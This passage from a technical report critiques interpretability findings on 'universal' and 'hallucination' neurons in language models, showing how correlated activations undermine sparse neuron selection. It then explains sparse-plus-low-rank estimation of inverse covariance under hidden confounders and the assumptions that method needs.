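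Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the model's predictions substantially, especially in the first layer, while zeroing all the others reportedly changed them very little. The second result is hard to believe if it means zeroing about 94 percent of the feed-forward neurons. The comparison would be more convincing with equal numbers of neurons from each group.

### Hallucination neurons

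Correlated activations also make it hard to tell which neurons are responsible for a behavior. Gao and colleagues (2025) reported that a tiny set of feed-forward neurons predicts when a language model will make up an answer. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) tested this claim, mainly on Gemma 3 4B.

They took 2,000 questions from each of three datasets, asked each question ten times, and kept those that the model always or never answered correctly. They then trained a classifier on all 348,160 feed-forward neurons, using an L1 penalty to set most weights to zero. The neurons with nonzero weights were the hallucination neurons. The table shows how well the classifier separated made-up answers from correct ones (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect), along with three checks on the chosen neurons.

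| Dataset | Neurons chosen | Classifier score | Correlated above 0.7 with an unchosen neuron | Overlap between resampled runs | Also chosen with an L2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 10 | 0.820 | 7 | 0.47 | 10% |
| BioASQ | 8 | 0.974 | 8 | 0.69 | 25% |
| NQ-Open | 4 | 0.628 | 4 | 0.45 | 0% |

The 22 chosen neurons predict made-up answers, but 19 of them had a close substitute outside the set. Suppose two neurons have identical activations and the classifier needs a total weight of 2. Weights of 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1 give the same predictions and the same L1 penalty, which adds up the sizes of the weights. When the activations are only nearly identical, small accidents in the training data determine which neuron gets the weight. An L2 penalty adds up the squares instead, so it is lowest when the weight is split evenly.

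The classifier trained on NQ-Open scored 0.809 on BioASQ, even though the neuron sets for the two datasets had no neuron in common. We would expect this if many neurons carry the same signal. Cavus and colleagues don't identify the signal's source. Part of the correlation may come from their measure of activity, which normalizes each neuron's contribution to its layer. If neurons in a layer share a divisor, it can make their measured activities correlate, as it did with Pearson's bone ratios.

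Silencing nine of the neurons lowered accuracy on TriviaQA from 49.6 to 47.2 percent, while silencing random neurons in the same layers lowered it to 48.2 percent. The first drop was statistically significant compared with the untouched model, but the test did not compare it with the random control. The evidence that these neurons have a special causal role is therefore weak.

### Separating direct links from hidden causes

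The studies above all use correlations, which mix direct influence with the effects of common causes. Another statistical method tries to separate the two without measuring the common causes. It starts from the inverse of the covariance matrix, where the entry for two variables is zero if they have no partial correlation given all the others.

Yu and Honorio (2026), in *Provable Guarantees and Efficient Learning of Structural Equation Models with Latent Confounders*, derive how hidden causes change this matrix. If $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the observed variables, then

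$$\Sigma^{-1} = S + L.$$

The matrix $S$ is what would remain if the researcher could also control for the hidden causes. It is sparse if there are few direct links. $L$ contains the combined effect of the hidden causes, and its rank is at most the number of hidden causes.

For example, the hundred activations from the start of this report have one common cause and no direct links. Their covariance matrix has 5 on the diagonal and 4 everywhere else. Its inverse is the sum of $S$, which has 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, and $L$, whose entries are all about −0.01. If a direct link between the first two activations added −0.3 to their entry in the inverse, that entry would be about −0.31, while the other off-diagonal entries would stay at about −0.01.

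In practice, researchers know only an estimate $\hat\Sigma$ and have to find the split. They choose the $S$ and $L$ that minimize

$$\text{tr}\big(\hat\Sigma(S+L)\big) - \log\det(S+L) + \lambda\lVert S\rVert_1 + \mu\lVert L\rVert_*,$$

with the constraints that $S+L$ is a valid inverse covariance and that $L$ has no positive eigenvalues. The first two terms measure the fit to the data. The third is an L1 penalty that pushes entries of $S$ to zero, and the fourth penalizes the sum of $L$'s singular values, which keeps its rank low. Ma and colleagues credit the approach to Chandrasekaran and colleagues. They found that the version without $L$ failed on 25 of 33 datasets because the covariance matrices were nearly impossible to invert reliably.

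The split is trustworthy only under several assumptions:

- **Linear effects.** Each variable is a weighted sum of its causes plus noise. Reading a zero as independence also requires normally distributed data.
- **Few direct links and few hidden causes.** Otherwise $S$ isn't sparse or $L$ doesn't have a low rank.
- **Widespread hidden causes.** If a hidden cause affects only a few variables, its part of $L$ is sparse too, and the method can't tell it from direct links.
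- **Enough independent samples.** With $p$ variables, $r$ hidden causes and $s$ direct links, the number needed grows with the larger of $s \log p$ and $rp$.

Even then, $S$ can contain entries for pairs that don't influence each other, because two variables that both affect a third become dependent once the researcher controls for it.

Yu and Honorio present the method for fields such as genetics and finance, and none of the neuron studies above uses it. It would handle some hidden common causes in neural networks better than others. Position affects many activations and needs only about 9 to 13 dimensions, so $L$ could capture much of its effect. The normalization scale multiplies activations, which violates the first assumption. Taking logarithms of their magnitudes would turn the product into a sum but lose the signs. Massive activations in Llama 2 are even harder to handle because they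 are far from normally distributed and mostly affect two coordinates. The method could easily report a direct link between coordinates 1415 and 2533, although neither influences the other.
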